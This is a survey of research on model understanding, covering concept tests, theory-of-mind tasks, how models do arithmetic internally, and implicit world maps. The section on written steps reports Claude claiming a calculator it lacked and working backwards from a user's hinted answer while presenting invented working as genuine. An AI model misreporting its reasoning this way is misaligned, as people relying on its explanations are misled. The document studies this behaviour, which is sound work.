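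They answer that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the middle line has eight will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a question about the middle line exposes it. If examiners know the usual misunderstandings, they can choose a small set of questions that nobody with any of those misunderstandings would get entirely right.

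Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant example x into valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of all interpretations that people actually have, right or wrong. A keystone is a set of questions S, with none to spare, such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A *person* who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept, but this guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A language model might give the right answer about the middle line and still accept any short poem about cherry blossom as a haiku. No examiner would test for that, because no student makes that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if models misinterpret concepts in the same ways as people. (Strictly, it would be enough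 if every possible misinterpretation by a model produced a wrong answer on the keystone questions.) A model that passes the keystone without the correct interpretation has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. For each concept, the models then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, write an example under given conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

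The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1.

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. In another case, it correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then offered 4 as a possible length for the third side of a triangle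 with sides of 7 and 2, even though 4 and 2 add up to only 6.

The rhyme example suggests that the models' idea of the concept is inconsistent, not just odd. To check this, the researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation to classify what they had written. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

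The paper's claims about people are less well supported than its claims about models. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. It still guesses that people would do better than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they extended the keystone to require up to four correct judgements of examples as well as a definition, passing it predicted further success only slightly better. That supports their claim about the models, but they offer only selected examples for their claim that no person would make such mistakes.

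People who understood the concepts would probably struggle with some of the tasks. In game theory, models had to write payoff tables that met extra conditions, such as never repeating a number. Two of the seven models failed every one of these tasks, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only 22%. The psychology tasks asked whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a given bias. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer, but informed people could reasonably disagree with it. So the results show that models from 2024 and early 2025 were much better at defining concepts than at applying them, but not how much wider this gap is than the one in people. The argument about exams doesn't depend on these results. Anyone who uses a human exam to certify a model is assuming something about how models go wrong, and that assumption has to be tested.

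### Where Sam thinks the chocolate is

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and know. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate.

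Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to a series of language models. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 did better. Kosinski argued that either these models had a theory of mind or the tests that psychologists had used for decades didn't measure one.

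Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of Kosinski's stories slightly so that the familiar answers became wrong. One was the story about Sam. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 answered the original versions correctly, giving a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of", and 98% to "basket" for where John thinks the cat is.

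| Alteration | Familiar answer, now wrong | GPT-3.5's probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The containers are transparent | The first container | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | Basket | 97% |
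| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

The model's answers also depended on the phrasing of the question. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5's answer was that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. But when the prompt described her as delighted to find the bag and loving eating what was in it, the most likely next word was "popcorn". Adding an extra space before one of the sentences changed that to "chocolate".

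Ullman argues that eight failures can outweigh a long list of successes. He compares this to a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would call that 99% success at multiplication, because a machine that had learned to multiply would have no special difficulty with the larger numbers. The comparison works only if the alterations are trivial. Ullman argues from research on children that they are, but he didn't test his versions on people.

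Kosinski's published version of the study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), is stricter. Each task includes the false-belief story, three close variants in which the person's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts across the eight stories correctly, so a model that always gave the familiar answer would solve none. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, again about as many as six-year-olds.

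That ruled out the crudest shortcut, but others remained possible. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-4's training data probably included the tests researchers had taken from earlier publications, so the model might have memorised their wording. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for further controls against learned associations in their reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* Researchers who study animals face a similar problem and have dealt with it by gathering evidence from many different tests.

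A wrong answer can also mislead. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step to find out what caused the errors. Often the models had failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model with that gap could reason correctly about what follows from a belief and still give the wrong answer, because it had not inferred that Sam had seen the popcorn. The errors are therefore weaker evidence that the model can't reason about beliefs, but they still count against expecting it to respond as a person would, since people make that inference without noticing.

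*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared several models with 1,907 people and found that test scores could overstate or understate a model's ability. GPT-4 matched or beat people at identifying false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. LLaMA2, a model from Meta, beat people only on the faux pas test. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that LLaMA2's lead was illusory. It may have tended to answer that people don't know things, which is the right answer for every genuine faux pas. GPT-4 scored low because it tended not to commit to a conclusion, rather than because it couldn't draw the inference.

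### Newer models and what a closed gap shows

Models from 2025 do much better on altered stories. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because Ullman's stories had been public for years and might have been in the training data, the researchers wrote new ones with the same kinds of alteration. The models were consistently harder to mislead. The only complete failures were on new versions of two alterations to the cat story, transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on". In its written reasoning, Claude called the altered story a "classic false belief task". It seems to have recognised the plot and given the usual answer, as GPT-3.5 had done in 2023.

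De Haan and colleagues think the newer models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. But their evidence is mostly behavioural, and different mechanisms could produce the same improvement.

In a follow-up to HANS, McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the same 30 sentence patterns as HANS, and its accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of the test. To check whether BERT had learned to work out who did what, they repeated the training with some of the patterns left out. BERT did learn something general, since it scored 100% on pairs that swapped subject and object, up from 0%, although the extra training had included no such pairs. But it scored 0% on passive sentences where the implication holds, like the first pair about the judge and the actor, which it had always got right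 before the extra training. The new pairs still included passives where the implication fails, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, treating any passive as a sign that the implication fails.

So a closed gap rules out particular explanations. A model that scores 100% where word overlap misleads isn't relying on word overlap there, and a model that answers correctly on all eight of Ullman's altered stories isn't just repeating the familiar answer. Many other mechanisms remain possible, including the human one. The result is more informative if the model wasn't trained on that kind of change, and even more so if it also handles changes the test's designers hadn't initially thought of. Ullman, who apologised to future researchers in a footnote for publishing even these eight alterations, wrote that if he published a systematic list, models could learn to handle everything on it without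 anyone finding out what they had learned.

He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that we can accept false-belief stories as a good test for children and still doubt a model that passes them. We know other things about children, such as how much less language they have heard. Mancoridis and colleagues' keystones give a precise version of this idea, in which a test can be valid for one population and invalid for another. De Haan and colleagues take the opposite view for the purposes of their study and treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because on either view a model that fails when the box is made of glass lacks something that people have, and a model that passes every such test might still fail one that nobody has thought of.

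Looking inside the models can narrow the possibilities further. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, intervened on the activations of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, and compared those activations across matched stories. They wanted to know whether the models had memorised the usual plots, had circuitry specialised for reasoning about minds, or used something more general. In the middle layers they found a group of attention heads (components that move information between words) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same activity appears in stories about out-of-date photographs, where a camera records the cat in the basket before someone moves it, and in tasks that use no natural language, so it isn't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have computations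 specific to beliefs.

A mechanism like this would work on the original stories because a false belief and an out-of-date photograph both fail to match the world. It might also help explain Ullman's results. The transparent bag is still labeled "chocolate" but holds popcorn, so a mismatch detector would respond as it does to the original story. Some other part of the model would have to work out that Sam can see the popcorn. This is only a guess, because Ullman tested a different model and nobody examined its activations.

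## Mental arithmetic in language models and the explanations they give for it

A model's mechanism is easier to study in arithmetic than in stories about beliefs. There are only 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run them all and record when each part of a model becomes active. We also know one human method, because schools teach it: add the last digits, carry if necessary, then add the next digits. If a language model answers 36 + 59 with 95 and then describes carrying the 1, it seems to have used that method too.

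*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at 95. The model does this in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any steps, and the researchers found no sign that it carries a digit.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to stand in for part of Claude. It approximately reproduces the output of Claude's units using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A person can often give a feature a label, such as "the sum ends in 5", by looking at the texts that activate it.

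For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer. They delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the routes from the prompt to the answer. Since the diagram describes the stand-in network, they test it on Claude itself by suppressing some features and checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

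For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two main parallel routes. The first estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding numbers of about those sizes, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

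The last digit and the size estimate are enough to give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough, since any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same answer. No step here corresponds to carrying a 1. Schoolchildren have to carry because they add the columns separately, but the size estimate uses the whole numbers from the start.

Interventions on Claude support most of this picture. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98, which is still about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The diagram is therefore a good approximation but not exact.

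There is a mathematical reason for the step that recognises pairs of digits. A unit or feature of this kind adds up what it receives and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Let p(a) be what it receives from the first number and q(b) what it receives from the second, with the threshold at zero. To detect "the sum is 5" in one step, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

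p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding these and regrouping gives

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the unit would also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which a stored table of digit pairs provides.

Many people have memorised the same table, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, so this part of the mechanism is familiar. The rest differs from the method taught in schools, although it is a little like estimating an answer and then correcting the last digit.

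Claude also uses this mechanism in text that isn't written as arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and this one ended at minute 45. The feature was also active in a list of references, where few readers would notice any addition, when Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998.

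### Why the explanation doesn't match

When asked how it got 95, Claude replied "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then described adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude produced the answer in this conversation, to check whether asking in words had made it switch methods. They found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training text, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the right number tended to follow "36+59=". Since training scores only the output, an explanation scores well if it resembles what a person would have written, whether or not it describes what happened inside the model.

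The answer and the explanation are therefore both human-like, but for separate reasons, and the explanation adds almost no evidence about how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude has no insight into its real method, so the explanation doesn't imply that Claude was hiding it.

The tracing method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases they published capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Where the stand-in network fails to reproduce Claude's activations, the diagram contains a correction that nobody can interpret. The stand-in network also copies Claude's attention, the part of the computation that determines which earlier words Claude draws on, so the diagram doesn't explain how Claude selects those words. This can leave out the most important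 step. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed the letter B being copied from the correct option, but not how Claude had recognised 1945 as correct.

These gaps matter less for addition, because researchers can check a feature's label against all 10,000 sums. The check is worth making because the Anthropic team, working from examples of ordinary text alone, at first took a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, describes replications and extensions of the tracing work by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. The method also finds familiar mechanisms. In the Anthropic study, it traced a medical diagnosis through steps a doctor would recognise.

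### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how models store numbers. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave GPT-J every whole number from 0 to 360 and found strong cycles of length 2, 5 and 10 in its activations, so the activations for 3, 13 and 23, for instance, share some features.

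They describe the activations for a number a using a itself and, for each cycle length T, the pair

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

This is the position of a on a circle with T evenly spaced marks, so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark used circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. For example, 17 is at mark 1 on the circle of 2, mark 2 on the circle of 5, mark 7 on the circle of 10 and mark 17 on the circle of 100.

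Every number from 0 to 99 has its own position on the circle of 100, so the smaller circles look unnecessary. The AI company Goodfire, in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, suggests that they make up for imprecision, but says the question is open. Neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 17 into 16 or 18. On the circle of 2, 16 and 18 are both on the opposite side from 17.

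To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum a′ + b and replaced the activations for a′ with their own description of a different number, a. The description consists of nine numbers, two for each circle and one for a itself. They then measured how far this moved the model towards the answer to a + b. The description scored 7.21, while copying in the real activations for a scored 8.34. A description fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

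If numbers are positions on circles, then adding them means turning. Starting at the position of a and turning by the angle of b leads to the position of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. Writing a and b for the two angles, the new position is given by

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

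For 6 + 8, the four circles give:

| Circle | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Total angle | Mark reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, the same as 144° | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

On the circle of 10, the first formula gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95), which is about −0.81, the cosine of 144°. The total angle is more than a full turn, but a full turn doesn't change the position on the circle, so there is nothing to carry. The circle of 10 shows that the answer ends in 4, and the circle of 100 shows that it is about 14. In much the same way, one of Claude's two routes finds the last digit and the other finds the approximate size.

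Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the circles for both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the circles for the sum, and later layers turn those into the answer. But the researchers couldn't find where the model multiplies cosines and sines, and they call the trigonometric formula a hypothesis. Other researchers have found small networks that add on circles in a different way. The circles for the sum also accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'. The claim that these models store numbers on circles and use them to add is therefore much better supported than the claim in the paper's title that they do trigonometry.

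### Six months after August

Months are a good test of the idea because they form a cycle. Earlier studies had found that language models arrange the months in a ring in their activations. A natural guess is that when a model is asked which month comes six months after August, it starts at August and moves halfway around the ring.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 on the circles it uses for ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 to February.

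The best evidence comes from copying the intermediate result from one prompt to another. The researchers first searched the activations at layer 18 for the few directions that hold the result of the calculation. They then ran the question about August and copied the values in those directions into a prompt asking for the sum of two other numbers. Llama tended to answer 14. If it had been counting around a circle of months, the copied result would have been "February", not 14. Questions with different sums but the same answer, such as 9 and 21, which both lead to September, also produced different numbers.

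The reverse also worked. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Across such tests, Llama gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly.

In the tests that moved results from months to sums, Llama gave the predicted number in only slightly more than 60% of cases, even counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. However, it never answered with a month.

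Much of the addition happens in 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in one part of layer 18. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in that part left it at 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, one for each size of circle. Switching off just the two units for the circle of 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if that circle separates odd numbers from even ones.

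The mechanism also helps to explain Llama's errors. On questions about up to 12 months ahead, Llama was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Often it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, as when it worked out 30 for "twenty months after October" but didn't turn it into June. When Feucht and colleagues took questions that Llama had answered wrongly and moved the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the correct total came out in 63% of cases.

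*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this failure goes. Llama answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the months to add came to 12 or less, because those totals need no conversion. Across all totals up to 96, it was right 36.3% of the time. People also lose count over long stretches, but someone who knows the calendar has no particular trouble getting from December to January.

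Feucht and colleagues list several limits. They studied one model and three kinds of cycle (months, weekdays and hours), and only questions that require counting forwards. They didn't examine how Llama turns 14 into February, the step that often fails. To control the answer by directly changing the positions on the circles, they had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural values. Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason.

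Todd and colleagues' results also suggest that the circles are only part of the mechanism. They trained Llama to put numbers at more exact positions on its circles, without scoring its answers, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the correct answers gave 71.9%. But when they copied only the more exact positions into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else that the training changed.

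### One algorithm or many rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. As Lindsey and colleagues summarise this view, particular units respond to patterns in the numbers and promote matching answers, and their combined effect produces the right answer. For instance, one unit might promote answers within a certain range, and another might promote answers that end in 5.

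The two accounts partly describe the same thing at different scales. A unit that is active whenever the sum ends in 4 is a rule of thumb when viewed alone, but it is also one part of a circle formed with the units for the other last digits. Claude's features for "about 92" and "ends in 5" look like rules of thumb too, but they are connected in an orderly way, with digit pairs leading to last digits and last digits leading to complete answers.

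The two accounts suggest different kinds of errors. A model that uses a collection of separate rules could lack any one of them, so it might get 47 + 38 wrong and every similar sum right. A model that adds by rotating around circles should handle all sums of a similar size about equally well, and its mistakes should be systematic. Switching off Llama's units for odd and even numbers produced such mistakes. But some of Claude's features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, don't fit any circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together, so the evidence supports a mixture of methods. On either account, the model isn't working through the columns from right to left as children learn to do.

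### Sums that need a longer look ahead

A mechanism unlike ours can still be reliable. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of the 10,000 two-number sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, and few people would do as well in their heads. The older models GPT-J and Pythia got 80.5% and 77.2% right. Knowing how a model adds is most useful for predicting which sums it will get wrong.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, did this for longer numbers. Many language models write an answer one digit at a time from the left, but carries come from the right. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether a carry will arrive from the columns the model hasn't written yet. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look only one column ahead.

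Their rule works as follows. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column, and let m be the largest carry that could possibly come into that column. The carry out of it then lies between

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. If the two values are equal, the model knows the carry. If they differ, it guesses.

When a model adds two numbers, the largest possible carry into a column, m, is 1. For 147 + 293, the middle digits give t = 4 + 9 = 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the correct first digit of 440. For 147 + 255, the middle digits give t = 4 + 5 = 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 but 10/10 is 1, the carry into the first column depends on the last column. There, 7 + 5 = 12, which carries a 1 into the middle column. That raises the middle sum to 10, which carries a 1 into the first column. The correct answer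 is 402, but a model that uses only the next column to predict the carry will start with a 3 about half the time.

The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on five sets of sums with different patterns of carrying. Both models did poorly on the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits added up to 9, and did well in the other three. One of the two difficult sets contained no carries. A child working out 256 + 142 on paper would have nothing to carry, but a model that can't take the last column into account has no way to determine that.

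Probes gave a similar result. While the models were producing the first digit, a probe could read the last digit of the answer from their activations less than 24% of the time. It read the middle digit notably better.

Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, which they note is close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6% on sums given without a worked example. But their calculation treats the 19 possible values of t as equally common, when 9 is the most common and comes up for 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Correcting for this lowers the rule's expected accuracy to about 95%. That is still close to the measured figures, but the five sets of sums are better evidence because they show that the errors occur where the rule predicts.

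The rule predicts more errors when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the largest possible carry is 3, so the model has to guess whenever t ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the middle digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The last digits add up to 21, which carries 2 and brings the 28 to 30, so the correct carry is 3 and the answer is 901. Guessing 2 gives an answer in the 800s. Baeumel and colleagues report that accuracy falls with each extra number much as the rule predicts. They conclude that Llama 3 8B has the same limitation, although it writes up to three digits at once.

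Whether this counts as a non-human error depends on which human method we compare it with. Someone adding on paper, from the right, would find 147 + 255 no harder than most sums with two carries. But someone adding aloud from the left might well begin with "three hundred and..." and have to go back, whereas these models can't revise a digit once they have written it.

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. However, according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), Bie and colleagues provided strong evidence in 2026 that carries are hard even for frontier and reasoning models, because a digit at one end of the answer can depend on digits at the other.

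### When written steps carry the computation

Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 came after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. Steps that a model writes out first can help, because everything it writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. A carry noted on one line can be used on the following line, so a model that adds in an unfamiliar way internally could still use the school method in writing. But a model can also write out steps first and then get its answer another way.

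Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps matched its internal computation on one problem but not on another. Both problems required it to work out an intermediate quantity. When the quantity was the square root of 0.64, a trace of the computation showed Claude finding the square root of 64 and using the result, as its written steps said. When the quantity was the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed only a guess and no sign of a calculation, though the researchers note that their method might have missed one.

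In a third version, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude's written steps again went from the cosine to the final answer, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (In radians, the true value is about 0.755.) Suppressing the features for the user's 4 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, Claude's steps led to that answer instead. With the square root, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user said.

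That last test needs no access to the inside of the model. If a wrong hint changes the working without appearing in it, the working isn't the real source of the answer. The two cases also suggest that the working is less trustworthy when the model can't do the calculation, since Claude's steps were genuine for a calculation it could do and invented for one it couldn't. But these are a few hand-picked prompts, and the researchers had a good idea beforehand of what they would find.

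Dalton studied written column addition more systematically. He used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have published versions saved at successive stages of training. The earliest version he tested was trained on example answers, and the next was also trained on judgements about which of two answers was better. The final version was trained further with rewards for answers a program could check. All three added numbers of two, four and six digits, either giving the answer at once or writing out the steps first.

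Writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The earlier versions had no statistically significant gain, although the difference between the final version's gain and the earliest version's wasn't significant either. Swapping the written steps between versions gave a clearer result. All three were more accurate when they continued from steps the final version had written. The last stage of training seems to have improved the quality of the written steps more than the ability to use them.

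Dalton then tested whether the written carries mattered by preventing the model from drawing on chosen parts of its own text. Hiding the line where it used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line, apparently because the model could recover the carry from the line before, where it had worked it out. When Dalton hid both lines, the final version of the model changed the corresponding digit of its answer significantly more often than when he hid two random lines. So the model relied partly on the written carry, which hiding only one line would not have shown. Hiding both lines also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so losing the carry may not explain the whole effect.

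Probes could read the carries from the model's activations about equally well in its earliest and final versions. But when Dalton altered the activations to change a carry from 0 to 1, the answer almost never changed in the right way. Copying activations from a matching sum failed in all 64 tests. Another method, which first learned which part of the activations to swap, produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases at best. The model may store carries in a form that these methods can't isolate, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use.

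These results cover only one family of small models, and only the cases where the model finished its working, which the final version often failed to do on six-digit sums. The effect also seems to vary with the task, since the versions differed less in how much they relied on written borrowing when subtracting than in how much they relied on written carrying when adding.

A model can depend on a wrong carry as much as on a right one, so relying on written steps doesn't guarantee that the steps are good. The middle version's predictions were about as sensitive to its written carries as the final version's, but writing them didn't improve its accuracy nearly as much.

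## Correct routes and orbits without a coherent map or law

A taxi driver who always finds the shortest way across a city knows how its streets connect, and can find another route when a street is closed. A transformer can learn to give directions by predicting the next turn in millions of written routes, without seeing a map. Correct directions can make it seem to have worked out the map itself. Such a map would be a world model, the term researchers use for an internal picture of a domain's possible states and the rules for moving between them.

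Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and wrote out routes as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks through the streets.

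All three models did very well by the usual standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for pairs of start and destination points that were not in their training data. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

### Two routes to the same corner

Legal turns alone are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

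Their own tests cover longer continuations. For example, a town might have eight corners, with A, B, C and D in a row from west to east and E, F, G and H directly south of them. A street joins each corner to its neighbours. From A, the routes "East" and "South, East, North" both end at B. A driver has the same options after either route, so a model with the right map should accept the same continuations after both.

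The route "East, East" ends at C. A driver can go west, east or south from either B or C, so testing only the next turn can't distinguish these corners, but testing longer continuations can. From B, "East, East" leads to D, but from C the second step leaves the town. "South, East, East" and "East, South, East" also work from B but not from C. If a model accepted all three continuations from B but rejected only two from C, it would score 2/3 for distinguishing the corners, counting just these three.

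In the real test, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. A perfect map would score 1 in each of the last two columns.

| Routes in training | Next turn legal | Same corner, same continuations | Different corners told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

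The scores depend partly on the 1% threshold, though Vafa and colleagues also tried other settings. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their approach with a method that needs no such threshold.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their drawing program kept every intersection in its real place and added a false street only when it couldn't fit a route onto the true map. The resulting map still included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they randomly changed directions in correct routes, as often as the model made mistakes. Those routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random slips.

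### Forcing a detour

To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
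| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A rough calculation suggests that the shortest-route model failed on nearly every route with even one detour. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of that length has a 0.99³⁸, or 68%, chance of containing none, which is close to the model's 69% success rate.

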